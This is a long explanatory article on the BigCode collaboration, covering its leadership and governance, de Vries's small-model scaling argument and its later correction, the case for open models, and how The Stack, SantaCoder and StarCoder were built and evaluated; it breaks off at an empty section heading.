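# The people who led and built BigCode: Harm de Vries, Leandro von Werra and the core contributors

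## How BigCode was organised and who held which role

BigCode is an open research collaboration that builds language models for code and the datasets used to train them. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organisations, runs it jointly with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public download. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the project together from its start in September 2022, and several hundred researchers from other companies and universities joined them. Its best-known products are The Stack, a public collection of source code, and the StarCoder models.

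A code model is a large language model trained mainly on source code. It learns by predicting the next fragment of a file, and after enough training it can finish a half-written function or write one from an English description. GitHub's Copilot, a commercial assistant built on such a model, had attracted over a million professional developers by early 2023, according to *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023).

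Outsiders knew little about how companies made these systems. OpenAI sold access to its code model, Codex, through a paid interface but did not release the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Meta and Salesforce published the weights for their models InCoder and CodeGen, but not the full training data or the methods they had used to clean it. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute this secrecy to the models' commercial value and to legal uncertainty about distributing training data and models. The legal worry was real, since plaintiffs had sued over Copilot before StarCoder came out. In *The Mission*, BigCode's organisers object that such secrecy prevents outside scrutiny and keeps all but a few rich laboratories from taking part.

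According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), the plan before the launch was to release a model with 12 billion parameters (weights) that matched Codex on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and APPS. Codex was an awkward target because OpenAI had never released it. The closest model anyone could test was a paid one named code-cushman-001, which may or may not be the one in OpenAI's paper.

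StarCoder has 15.5 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues report that it matches or outperforms code-cushman-001. The base version matches rather than outperforms it on HumanEval problems in 19 programming languages, where both models solve about 22% at the first attempt on average. The base version is ahead in only eight languages and is well behind in Ruby.

### Founding and releases

The idea for BigCode came up in Utrecht, in a conversation between de Vries and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. According to Hughes and colleagues, de Vries started the conversation and suggested that ServiceNow and Hugging Face jointly lead a collaboration for code like BigScience. BigScience was a year-long workshop in which hundreds of researchers built a multilingual language model, BLOOM, and released it in July 2022. ServiceNow's *BigCode, from research to product* says instead that the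 idea arose between the two men, both inspired by BigScience. Neither account is independent, since de Vries is an author of the first and his employer published the second. They agree on the place and the people, but neither gives a date.

The companies then entered into a research collaboration agreement. It covered collecting code and filtering it by licence, training models, and preparing a set of tests with outside researchers. Before the official launch, ServiceNow staff spent several months listing and downloading GitHub repositories.

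ServiceNow and Hugging Face both supplied computers. At launch, BigCode planned to train the large model on ServiceNow's cluster. Instead, it trained the small first model on ServiceNow's machines, 96 older V100 processors, and the large one on a Hugging Face cluster of 512 A100s. Hughes and colleagues do not explain the change. They put the large run at 320,256 processor-hours, or about 26 days on the whole cluster.

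The companies announced BigCode on 26 September 2022. The main releases came in this order:

- 27 October 2022: The Stack, with more than 3 terabytes of permissively licensed code
- 15 November 2022: "Am I in The Stack", a tool for checking whether one's code is in the dataset, and the first opt-out process
- 1 December 2022: The Stack v1.1, enlarged to 6.4 terabytes
- 22 December 2022: SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters
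- 20 March 2023: The Stack v1.2
- 4 May 2023: StarCoder and StarCoderBase
- December 2023: the Governance Card
- February 2024: StarCoder2 and The Stack v2
- 7 October 2025: an article presenting BigCodeArena, a project for judging generated code by running it

The Governance Card misprints the year of The Stack v1.2 as 2022, which would put the dataset's third version before its first.

### Who decided

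Members could join any working group or task force, and could propose a new one and lead it if the steering committee approved. BigCode accepted people who had a professional research background and could commit time, and it expected most of them to belong to a university or a company laboratory. Invited experts could sit in on particular discussions without applying.

Each working group or task force was supposed to settle decisions among its members. If they could not agree, the lead of the working group steered the discussion, and the steering committee broke the tie only if that failed. For example, after the project identified a set of malicious files, the working group for legal and ethical questions chose to remove them and not to publish them as a dataset, although Li and colleagues concede that security researchers might have found them useful.

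Besides having the power to settle disputes, the committee set the research strategy and publication goals and oversaw every working group. The project's own descriptions of its role differ slightly. BigCode places "all technical governance" in the working groups and task forces, Hughes and colleagues call the committee's vote a last resort, and ServiceNow writes of the committee "making the final decisions", which it counts as an advantage because it speeds things up. These descriptions can all be true. The groups probably settled most technical questions, while the two companies made the larger choices about what to build and when to publish. The Governance Card contains no example of a tie that the committee had to break, so it is hard to be more exact.

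De Vries and von Werra led the committee. A core team supported them, at first with six members:

- from ServiceNow, Raymond Li, Denis Kocetkov and Sean Hughes
- from Hugging Face, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Loubna Ben Allal and Thomas Wolf

Yacine Jernite and Armel Randy (who signs papers as Armel Zebaze) of Hugging Face joined later, as did Joel Lamy-Poirier of ServiceNow Research. With the co-leads, that makes eleven people, six from Hugging Face and five from ServiceNow. Outside researchers could do the work and argue about it, but at least on paper, they had no share in running the project.

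Niklas Muennighoff is not on the core-team list, although he is the fourth author of the StarCoder paper and worked at Hugging Face when it appeared. The core team evidently consisted of people with an organising role, and a researcher could contribute a great deal without one.

### Size and staffing

When StarCoder was released on 4 May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants. Of these, 629 were from the research community, spread across 62 countries, with the largest groups in the United States (222) and India (60). Participants talked on 48 Slack channels, including 25 for task forces and seven for working groups, so much of the daily work presumably happened in small teams with narrow tasks.

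Membership figures are a poor measure of effort. BigCode had more than 1,200 members by early 2024, but in the StarCoder2 paper, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) count 417, roughly a third, as active in the project's collaboration tools during the four months in which the community developed that model. "Active" could mean anything from writing training code to posting a message.

Hughes and colleagues estimate that employees of the two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time staff for the duration of the project. That averages just over half a full-time post for each of the eleven people named above, and less if other employees who helped are counted. The organisers found volunteer time harder to estimate but put it at no less than the employees' time, which would mean that at least half the labour came from outside the two companies. Both figures are the organisers' own estimates,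 with no published timesheets to support them. Eight of the nine people who wrote the Governance Card worked for one of the host companies, and the ninth, Jennifer Ding, was at the Alan Turing Institute in London.

Apart from salaries and computing, BigCode's costs were modest. Hugging Face paid crowd workers $39,000 to label personal data in code, and ServiceNow spent about $6,000 on a community meetup in New Orleans.

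### Reading the credits: SantaCoder

The SantaCoder paper has 41 authors and ends with a section that sorts them into eight areas of work: the model licence, the dataset, opt-out, evaluation, training and architecture, the redaction of PII (names, passwords and other personal or secret information), the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units a model reads) and inference (running the finished model). The table gives the entries for the co-leads and the core team. For comparison, it also includes Muennighoff, as well as Christopher Akiki of ScaDS.AI, a research centre in Leipzig.

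| Person | Affiliation | Areas credited | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leandro von Werra | Hugging Face | all eight | 8 |
| Harm de Vries | ServiceNow Research | all except the dataset | 7 |
| Christopher Akiki | ScaDS.AI | licence, PII, dataset, tokenizer, opt-out | 5 |
| Loubna Ben Allal | Hugging Face | PII, dataset, training, evaluation | 4 |
| Raymond Li | ServiceNow Research | dataset, training, evaluation | 3 |
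| Denis Kocetkov | ServiceNow Research | dataset, opt-out | 2 |
| Joel Lamy-Poirier | ServiceNow Research | training, inference | 2 |
| Niklas Muennighoff | Hugging Face | training, evaluation | 2 |
| Sean Hughes | ServiceNow | licence, opt-out | 2 |
| Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis | Hugging Face | licence, opt-out | 2 |
| Yacine Jernite | Hugging Face | licence | 1 |

The co-leads took part in nearly everything, which fits their job of overseeing all the groups. Hughes and Muñoz Ferrandis appear only under legal and consent questions, and Lamy-Poirier only under model engineering. Akiki, who was not on the core team, has more entries than anyone except the co-leads. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that people outside the core team did substantial work across the project.

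But an entry does not record how many hours someone spent, or whether that person had the idea, wrote the code or attended the meetings. The areas also involve different kinds of work. Fifteen people are credited for PII and six for inference. Ben Allal and colleagues mention that twelve community members labelled code files by hand for the PII work, so an entry there might mean designing the redaction software or spending an afternoon labelling. Von Werra's eight entries therefore do not show that he did twice as much as Ben Allal, the paper's first author, who has four.

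The order of names within an area does not help much in identifying its leader, and the paper does not explain the order. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis comes first under the licence, but nine of the ten names there are in alphabetical order by first name, and he would come first in that order anyway. The names under opt-out are also alphabetical, except that Hughes comes first, which looks deliberate.

The list also omits Wolf, whose conversation with de Vries began the project, because he is not an author of the paper. Zebaze is missing as well.

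The later papers give less detail about individual roles. Neither the StarCoder paper by Li and colleagues, which has 67 authors, nor the StarCoder2 paper by Lozhkov and colleagues breaks down contributions by area. The only evidence of roles in them is the order of authors, with von Werra and de Vries in the last two places both times, and a few specific thanks. One of the people thanked is Jenny Hui of ServiceNow, who led the work on the agreement that brought in the chip maker NVIDIA as a third partner for training StarCoder2. Other evidence of who did what after 2022 has to come from narrower papers and from what people published under their own names.

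### BigCode in late 2026

BigCode still exists, but there is little sign of the large joint effort that produced StarCoder. The newest article on its Hugging Face page is about BigCodeArena and dates from October 2025. The page also lists recent papers by members, which makes the project look more active than it probably is. One of the latest is about how researchers report human annotation in language research and has no obvious connection with BigCode. StarCoder2 appears to have been the last big model that the two companies trained together under the BigCode name.

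The dataset has since had a new version, The Stack v3. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes it to Anton Lozhkov and colleagues at Hugging Face and notes that the collection had gone years without an update. Lozhkov was also first author of the StarCoder2 paper, so there is continuity of people, at least at Hugging Face.

It is less clear who runs BigCode now. BigCode's *Organization* page describes a steering committee led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face but doesn't name its members. The StarCoder2 paper, from February 2024, lists de Vries and von Werra as corresponding authors. Both are still on the project's member list, and there seems to have been no public announcement that either has stepped down or that the committee has dissolved. Von Werra also has other work, and in October 2026 co-wrote Channing's *Carbon-A* (2026), a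 Hugging Face article about finding genes in genomes. The two probably still lead BigCode in name, but with much less work to direct.

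## The co-leads' work and public arguments

Besides running BigCode, de Vries and von Werra argued publicly for training smaller models on more data and for publishing both the models and the data. The argument about size is mainly de Vries's, and it is easier to test because he put numbers on it.

### Harm de Vries

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, lists de Vries among its alumni. His papers there range from visual reasoning to code. One of them, *CLOSURE*, tested several models that had scored 97 to 99% on a standard test about pictures of simple objects. The models often failed when questions combined familiar phrases in new ways.

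At ServiceNow, de Vries worked on turning plain English into formal languages such as database queries, a narrow kind of programming. ServiceNow AI Research lists his papers on this from 2021 and 2022. He then led the company's language model lab, probably what ServiceNow Research calls the Now Foundation Models Lab, and later its StarCoder2 team. He also co-wrote *RepoFusion* (2023), which found that code models trained to use other files from the same project could outperform much larger models.

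His current work, as of late 2026, is unclear. His Hugging Face profile has listed an organisation called Graidd Technologies alongside BigCode, with no description of Graidd or his role there. A June 2026 copy of the profile shows two articles and three papers, all from 2023 and 2024.

### Leandro von Werra

Von Werra's best-known work outside BigCode is TRL, a Python library for training language models with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model's answers are scored and the model is gradually adjusted to produce more answers like those that score well. Several speaker biographies call him TRL's creator. He may have supplied those himself, but the project's own citation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, also lists him first of nine authors and dates the library to 2020. Others now do at least some of the work. Quentin Gallouédec, the last of the nine, announced version 1.4 on Hugging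 Face in 2026.

Von Werra also wrote *Natural Language Processing with Transformers*, a practical handbook, with Lewis Tunstall and Thomas Wolf, according to his DataTalks.Club biography. His Hugging Face profile lists him as a member of the group for CodeParrot, an earlier code model, but membership does not show what he did.

In early 2024 he was a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face. By 2025 he was its head of research, according to his biography for PyCon DE, a Python conference where he spoke. In the same biography, he "lead the BigCode project", which could be a typo for "led" or "leads". The AI Data Analytics Network gives his title as "Chief Loss Officer", a joke about loss, the number that model training is meant to reduce.

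He still works at Hugging Face, and some of his recent work is not about code. In spring 2026 his Hugging Face activity included a shared project on the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress text from Wikipedia, and by the autumn he was co-writing the genome article mentioned earlier.

### "Go smol or go home"

De Vries published his argument for small models in April 2023, in a blog post called *Go smol or go home*. It came out of discussions in BigCode's training working group, and von Werra suggested the title.

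A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance, and then built a model called Chinchilla according to their results. They also fitted a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

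Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The next term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the added loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less data.

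Researchers call the balance that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget "compute-optimal", but this counts only the compute used in training. A larger model also takes more compute each time it is used, so de Vries asked how much extra training a smaller model would need to reach the same loss.

Suppose a developer multiplies the optimal number of parameters by k_N, which is less than one, and the data by k_D. The loss stays the same if:

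A/N^α + B/D^β = A/(k_N·N)^α + B/(k_D·D)^β

At the optimum, moving a little computation from model size to data, or back, makes no difference to the loss. This means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Putting that into the equation above gets rid of A, B, N and D, and leaves:

k_D = (1 − (k_N^(−α) − 1)·β/α)^(−1/β)

The compute overhead is the extra training computation as a share of what the optimal model needs, and it equals k_N·k_D − 1. The overhead doesn't depend on the compute budget, so the trade-off is the same for small and large laboratories.

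Hoffmann and colleagues printed α and β as 0.34 and 0.28. De Vries suspected they had rounded these, and used 0.336 and 0.283 because those values agreed better with the predictions in the Chinchilla paper. For a model of half the optimal size, k_N^(−α) is 2^0.336, or about 1.26. The expression inside the outer brackets is then 0.78, and k_D is 2.4. Training a model with half the parameters on 2.4 times the data takes about 1.2 times the computation, an overhead of roughly 20%.

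That trade-off is worthwhile for any model that people use a lot. By a common estimate, running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it. The half-size model's savings would then offset its extra training compute once it had processed about 1.25 times as many tokens as the optimal model would have needed for training. De Vries pointed out that a developer who never meant to run the model should stay with the Chinchilla optimum.

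The compute overhead rises steeply as the model gets smaller. It is only 2.8% at 75% of the optimal size, but about 100% at 30% and 188% at 25%. De Vries called 30% the "critical model size", below which he thought further shrinking would be close to impossible in practice, although he described it as a region of diminishing returns and not a sharp threshold. The 30% figure is a judgement about how much overhead is acceptable, since nothing in the formula changes at that point. The formula's hard limit is at about 10%, where the expression in brackets reaches zero and no amount of data is enough.

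He then placed two existing models on the curve. Meta trained LLaMA-7B, which has 6.9 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. For the same computation, the formula gives an optimum of 12.5 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, so LLaMA-7B was about 57% of the optimal size, with an overhead of about 12%. BigCode's SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters and 236 billion tokens, was roughly 46% of the optimal size, with an overhead of about 28%, though de Vries found it harder to match to the curve. He concluded that developers could go a good deal smaller than either.

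### The Chinchilla correction

De Vries himself gave several reasons to treat the results with caution. They are sensitive to small changes in the constants, which depend on the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had not fitted their formula to small models trained for a very long time. Two models with the same loss might differ in how well they perform real tasks, and long training runs for small models can be harder to spread efficiently across a large cluster.

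He was right to worry about the constants. A year later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They got α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The DeepMind team had rounded its published values, as de Vries suspected. Its fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, a mistake de Vries could hardly have seen from outside. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

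The table compares de Vries's figures with those his formula gives with the corrected constants. He put the overhead at about 30%, but it is closer to 106%.

| Share of optimal size | Data needed, 2023 | Overhead, 2023 | Data needed, corrected | Overhead, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4 times | 2.8% | 1.4 times | 3% |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 20% | 2.5 times | 26% |
| 30% | 6.9 times | 100% | 8.7 times | 161% |
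| 25% | 11.6 times | 188% | 17.9 times | 347% |

The advice to shrink a model moderately barely changes. Shrinking it to 30% of the optimal size appears to require much more extra compute, and the hard limit rises from about 10% of the optimal size to about 15%. The new figures are also inexact. Moving β by one standard error in either direction, with α unchanged, gives a compute overhead of about 146% to 179% for a model at 30% of the optimal size.

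The correction also means that de Vries compared LLaMA-7B and SantaCoder with optimal models that were too small. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while those of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. With the corrected constants, LLaMA-7B is about 44% of the optimal size, with an overhead of around 40%, and SantaCoder is about 40%, with an overhead of nearly 60%. Both were still above his critical size, but by less than he thought.

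Later work gives mixed evidence on how far to trust such a formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the parameter counts behind the Chinchilla results and found that the main conclusions mostly held. That supports the estimate of the optimum, but de Vries's argument depends on what happens far from it, where the evidence is less favorable to the formula. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that a law of this type needs data from over-trained models, those trained well past the optimum, to fit properly. In one of its tests, on models with randomly varied designs, the Chinchilla formula's predictions of loss for one-billion-parameter models were off by 11.8 to 13.4%. Predictions from a version that accounts for a model's design were off by less than 0.72%.

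### Small models in practice

Developers moved in the direction that de Vries recommended. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) has the most useful experiments on this. It found that very small models could match larger ones if they had enough data. Quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, both in loss and on practical tests, which partly answers de Vries's worry that equal loss might hide unequal ability. But the paper also found that the Chinchilla fit overestimates the benefit of extra data in extremely long training runs, so his figures for the smallest models are probably too low even after the correction.

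Meta went well past the critical size, the limit of what de Vries thought sensible. It trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). With the corrected constants, the model is about a quarter of the optimal size and took a little over five times the training computation. The blog Educating Silicon, which recalculated de Vries's curve in 2024, put the increase in computation at 10 to 15 times, but it seems to have misread its own table, taking the increase in tokens per parameter for the increase in total tokens. Meta evidently thought the result worth the money.

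The post should not be credited with this change, because Meta had released LLaMA-7B before de Vries wrote it and companies had other reasons to build smaller models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He attributed the decrease partly to over-training, as customers began to use the models far more than companies had expected. He also cited distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, and the Chinchilla results, which had already shown that developers should use fewer parameters and more data. He did not expect the trend to last, and gave about an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4.

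BigCode was slow to take the advice. StarCoderBase, released a month after the post, had 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. That is about 65 tokens per parameter, close to the ordinary optimum by de Vries's own constants. StarCoder2 made the change. Its smallest version has 3 billion parameters and was trained on at least 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 1,100 per parameter. ServiceNow trained that version while de Vries led its StarCoder2 team, and it performs at least as well as StarCoderBase.

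This result is impressive for small models but is a poor test of his formula. The 3-billion-parameter model used about a third less training computation than StarCoderBase, and by his formula it should have done worse. Better data or other improvements must explain much of the gain.

Von Werra's colleagues at Hugging Face have also adopted the idea and the "smol" spelling. The company released a small language model called SmolLM in July 2024 and SmolLM2 that November, and von Werra's profile lists him in its "Smol Models Research" group.

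### The case for open models

De Vries and von Werra (2023) presented the argument about model size as part of BigCode's work in a talk called *BigCode*, given at a workshop on deep learning for code at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The abstract lists three achievements: the new model, The Stack with its opt-out, and evidence that developers had not yet reached the limit of training smaller models for longer. The argument fits BigCode's work because, among models that anyone can download, small ones are more useful to people without a large cluster.

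Von Werra and de Vries explained their case for openness most clearly in slides from February 2024, *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code*, which are on the website of Software Heritage, the archive that supplied code for The Stack v2. They criticise two ways of offering a model. If a company sells access but keeps the weights private, users cannot run the model on their own machines or study its inner workings, and they can adapt it only in limited ways. If a company publishes the weights but not the training data, programmers cannot find out whether the model learned from their code or have that code removed. Researchers also cannot look for biases in the data, reproduce the work, or check whether the test questions were in the training set, which would inflate the model's scores.

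The second criticism is more distinctive because it also applies to companies that call their models open. BigCode also had the most to show on this point. A chart in the slides shows models that outside groups trained on The Stack, such as StableCode, or adapted from StarCoder, such as WizardCoder. The chart is decent evidence that people used the releases, but it does not show how many of them checked the data for bias or contamination.

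In the product announcement *ServiceNow, Hugging Face, and NVIDIA Release StarCoder2* (DevOpsDigest, 2024), de Vries praises the model's "ethical data supply chain" and promises equal access for organisations of any size. Von Werra stresses "full data and training transparency". Neither man gives an argument for these claims there.

The obvious objection to publishing weights is that BigCode cannot withdraw a model from someone who has downloaded it, whereas a company that sells access can watch for abuse and close an account. This matters particularly for code models because they can help people write malware. The co-leads count the freedom to adapt a model among the advantages of open weights, but that freedom also lets users train it for harmful work.

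Neither the slides nor the StarCoder2 statements address this. BigCode's precautions included removing known malicious files from its training data and forbidding certain uses in the licence, but a determined attacker can supply new malicious examples and ignore the licence. A better defence of the 2023 release is that StarCoder was only about as good as a model OpenAI already sold, so it probably gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. That defence weakens as open models improve.

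The objection also doesn't apply to the half of their case that concerns training data. A developer could publish its training data, or at least let programmers search it and opt out, while keeping the weights private. Most of what von Werra and de Vries say about consent, bias and contaminated tests would still apply.

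## The researchers who built the dataset, models and tests

### Collecting the code

ServiceNow began downloading code in November 2021, ten months before BigCode's launch. Hughes and colleagues credit the company's team as a whole. Denis Kocetkov of ServiceNow Research probably had a central role in the work, since he is first author of the paper on The Stack and one of only seven people the SantaCoder paper credits with the dataset.

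In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe taking the names of 220.9 million repositories (project folders) from a public log of GitHub activity. They could download only 137.4 million, partly because owners had deleted others or made them private. The downloaded repositories held 51.8 billion files, of which only about one in ten was unique. The team left out binary files and most files over 1 MB, stored one copy of each remaining file, and ended up with 5.28 billion files totaling 92.36 TB.

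The Governance Card gives the size of the raw collection as 92 TB in one passage and 102 TB in another. The two figures probably use different units. Software that counts in powers of two uses a "terabyte" of about 1.1 trillion bytes, and 92.36 of those equal 101.6 ordinary terabytes.

The public dataset excludes most of this code. In the 30 languages of the first release, keeping only permissively licensed code reduced 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB. Adding languages and accepting more licences later increased the public dataset to 6.4 TB.

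*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls The Stack and its successor the most influential resource for training code models. That is a judgement, but people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by the day before StarCoder's release.

### Chenghao Mou and near-duplicates

Programmers often copy a file and change a few lines. A program can find exact copies by comparing files' digital fingerprints, but changing one character changes the fingerprint. Near-deduplication removes nearly identical files so that a model doesn't train on the same code repeatedly.

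Chenghao Mou, an independent researcher, is also among the seven people credited with the dataset. His Hugging Face profile lists a May 2023 article called "Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode". He was evidently a main contributor to the near-deduplication, although the papers don't say who designed it.

The method treats each file as a set of words and measures how far two sets overlap:

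J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two files is the number of words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. The permissively licensed dataset had 317 million files, which makes about 50 million billion pairs, far too many to compare directly.

MinHash avoids this problem. A hash function turns every word into an apparently random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each file. Each word in the two files combined is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the files' smallest numbers match only if both files contain that word. The chance of a match is therefore J. Kocetkov and colleagues used 256 such functions, so the share of functions that give a match is a good estimate of J. A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, groups files whose lists of numbers partly agree, and the program compares only files in the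 same group.

The team treated files as near-duplicates when J was above 0.85. This removed 38.6% of the files and 53.7% of the data by volume.

To find out whether this helped, Kocetkov and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on different versions of the Python data. They tested them on the 164 problems in HumanEval and reported pass@100, the share of problems that at least one of 100 attempts solves. In practice a model writes n = 200 programs for each problem, c of them pass the tests, and the score for k attempts is the average over all problems of:

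pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model solves a problem in only 2 of 200 attempts, that problem scores 1% at pass@1 but about 75% at pass@100. A model can therefore have a high pass@100 score even if most of its attempts fail.

With permissively licensed code, near-deduplication raised pass@100 from 27.2% to 37.0%, about the same as the 36.3% scored by a Codex model of similar size. With code under any licence, the score rose from 36.7% to 44.0%. Near-deduplication thus made up for the lower score that came from using only permissively licensed code, but a developer who ignored licences could still have scored higher by near-deduplicating all the code.

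After training, the team discovered that some of the training files contained the test questions. It removed those files and trained again, and the permissive model's score fell only to 36.0%, so the leak doesn't explain the result.

BigCode later made the method stricter. Ben Allal and colleagues found that comparing single words produced about 20% false positives, presumably because unrelated files can share a vocabulary. They switched to sequences of five words and lowered the threshold to 0.7, which removed another 16 to 20% of files. This produced a smaller gain of 1 to 3 points in pass@100 on HumanEval. StarCoder used the same settings. According to BigCode's *the stack dedup*, a stronger method also reduced the near-deduplicated dataset from 3 TB in version 1.1 to 2.7 TB in version 1.2.

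### Loubna Ben Allal and private information

In November 2022, Loubna Ben Allal of Hugging Face presented BigCode's plan for removing personal details and secret keys to paid services from the public code in its training data. A model can memorise this information and repeat it to strangers.

Her group's first system relied on rules. It searched for text in the form of an email or IP address and used an existing tool, detect-secrets, to look for keys. Further rules discarded likely mistakes, such as readable text that the tool had flagged as a key.

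The group tested the system on 400 hand-labelled files containing 214 emails, 99 IP addresses and 34 keys. The group measured recall, the share of real secrets that the system found, and precision, the share of its detections that were real. Both were above 90% for emails and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80%, but recall was only slightly over half. The test was also rather easy, because the group had used detect-secrets and its own search patterns to choose the files.

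For StarCoder, BigCode replaced the rules with a trained detector, which needed many more examples. In 35 countries, 1,399 crowd-workers labelled 12,000 files of about 50 lines each through Toloka, an online platform for small paid tasks, and marked 22,950 items. The organisers preselected 7,100 files likely to contain rare types of secret and drew the rest at random, which made this a fairer sample than the 400 files.

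BigCode set the pay at $7.30 an hour, just above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The highest US state minimum wage at the time was $16.50, and BigCode accepted workers only from countries where $7.30 bought as much as $16.50 did in the United States. The average worker earned about $27 for 3.1 hours. According to Hughes and colleagues, the organisers had considered services with salaried staff, but most providers would not give enough information or guarantees about pay.

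The 519 workers who completed a survey, about 37% of the total, gave an average of 4.92 out of 5 when asked whether they would like to join a similar project. Satisfied workers may have been more likely to answer. Still, BigCode published its pay rule and the reasoning behind it, so others can check or dispute them.

The detector started from StarEncoder, a small model that BigCode trained to read code. The team first trained it on 18,000 files that other models had labelled, then on files that the crowd-workers had labelled. The table compares it with the rules on 4,000 files held back for testing. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

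| Type | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | Detector: precision | Detector: recall | Detector: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| IP addresses | 71% | 88% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | – | – | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Passwords | – | – | 71% | 96% | 82% |
| Keys | 4% | 49% | 62% | 81% | 70% |
| Usernames | – | – | 52% | 75% | 61% |

The rule-based search still found about half of the keys, but its precision was under 4%, compared with almost 80% on the 400 files. Li and colleagues attribute the lower precision to false alarms in languages such as Go and C#, which the earlier test had hardly covered.

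The detector was a large improvement, but it still missed about one key in five. Missed keys are more serious than false alarms, because a missed key may still work, while a false alarm damages a line of training data. Hughes and colleagues summarise the detector's F1 score as 90%, which is accurate for names, emails and IP addresses but too high for passwords and keys. The team gave up on detecting usernames in code because the detector was too unreliable, but did replace the usernames of participants in GitHub discussions.

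### Raymond Li, Joel Lamy-Poirier and the models

Raymond Li of ServiceNow Research was first author of the StarCoder paper and joint first author of the SantaCoder paper, with Ben Allal and Kocetkov. Apart from the co-leads, his colleague Joel Lamy-Poirier is the only person the SantaCoder paper credits with both training the models and running them efficiently.

SantaCoder was partly preparation for training a large model. To learn which design choices were safe, the team trained a series of models of about SantaCoder's size, changing one thing at a time. Each run took 3.1 days.

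Two of the experiments tested design choices. Multi-query attention lets parts of a model share stored information, which saves memory and speeds up the model when it serves many requests at once. It lowered pass@100 on HumanEval by 1 to 4 points, though the comparison model was somewhat larger. Fill-in-the-middle training moves a piece from the middle of a file to the end, so that the model learns to complete code with text on both sides. Ben Allal and colleagues found that this lowered HumanEval scores by 2 to 4 points, although OpenAI researchers had argued that it did not harm ordinary left-to-right generation. Despite these small losses, they kept both features, and StarCoder used them too.

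The best-known experiment gave the paper its subtitle, "don't reach for the stars!" It concerned GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Other developers had used stars as a sign of quality, so the team trained a model only on files from repositories with at least five stars. Its pass@100 fell by 3 to 6 points across Python, Java and JavaScript. It also became worse at filling in a missing line, and its success rate in Java fell from 64% to 54%.

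The filter had removed more than 60% of the data, so the model trained on each remaining file about three times as often. This repetition alone could have caused the drop, but the scores diverged early in training, before repetition could have mattered much, so the team concluded that data quality was also to blame. The team didn't establish what was wrong with popular code. A model may learn more from a wide range of ordinary programs, but the experiment didn't test that.

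The final SantaCoder used stricter near-deduplication and a filter that removed files with very few or very many comments. It generally did better than InCoder, a model six times its size, but trailed models specialised in Python. It reached 49% on Python at pass@100, compared with 60% for a 2.5-billion-parameter Codex model.

StarCoder applied these choices on a much larger scale. The team trained StarCoderBase on a trillion tokens from 86 programming languages, GitHub discussions, notebooks and records of code changes. Eighteen volunteers looked through samples of 300 file types and rejected 36 of the types. The team then trained StarCoderBase on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder. They had left Swift out of the training data by mistake, but StarCoder solved 23% of the Swift problems in its tests.

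The table shows the share of Python problems that StarCoder and OpenAI's code-cushman-001 solved on the first try. MBPP is another set of short exercises, and DS-1000 contains more realistic data science tasks.

| Test | StarCoder | code-cushman-001 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.6% | 33.5% |
| MBPP | 52.7% | 45.9% |
| DS-1000 | 26.0% | 18.1% |

StarCoder tied on HumanEval and clearly led on the other two tests. BigCode had reached its target in Python, although OpenAI already sold a stronger model, code-davinci-002, which scored 45.9% on HumanEval.

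In a security test built around common programming weaknesses, about 40% of StarCoderBase's valid answers contained the weakness being tested for, compared with 42% for code-cushman-001. ServiceNow still adapted three models from the StarCoder family for its own products. The company reports that two of them made its developers 52% more productive but doesn't explain how it measured this.

### Niklas Muennighoff and the tests

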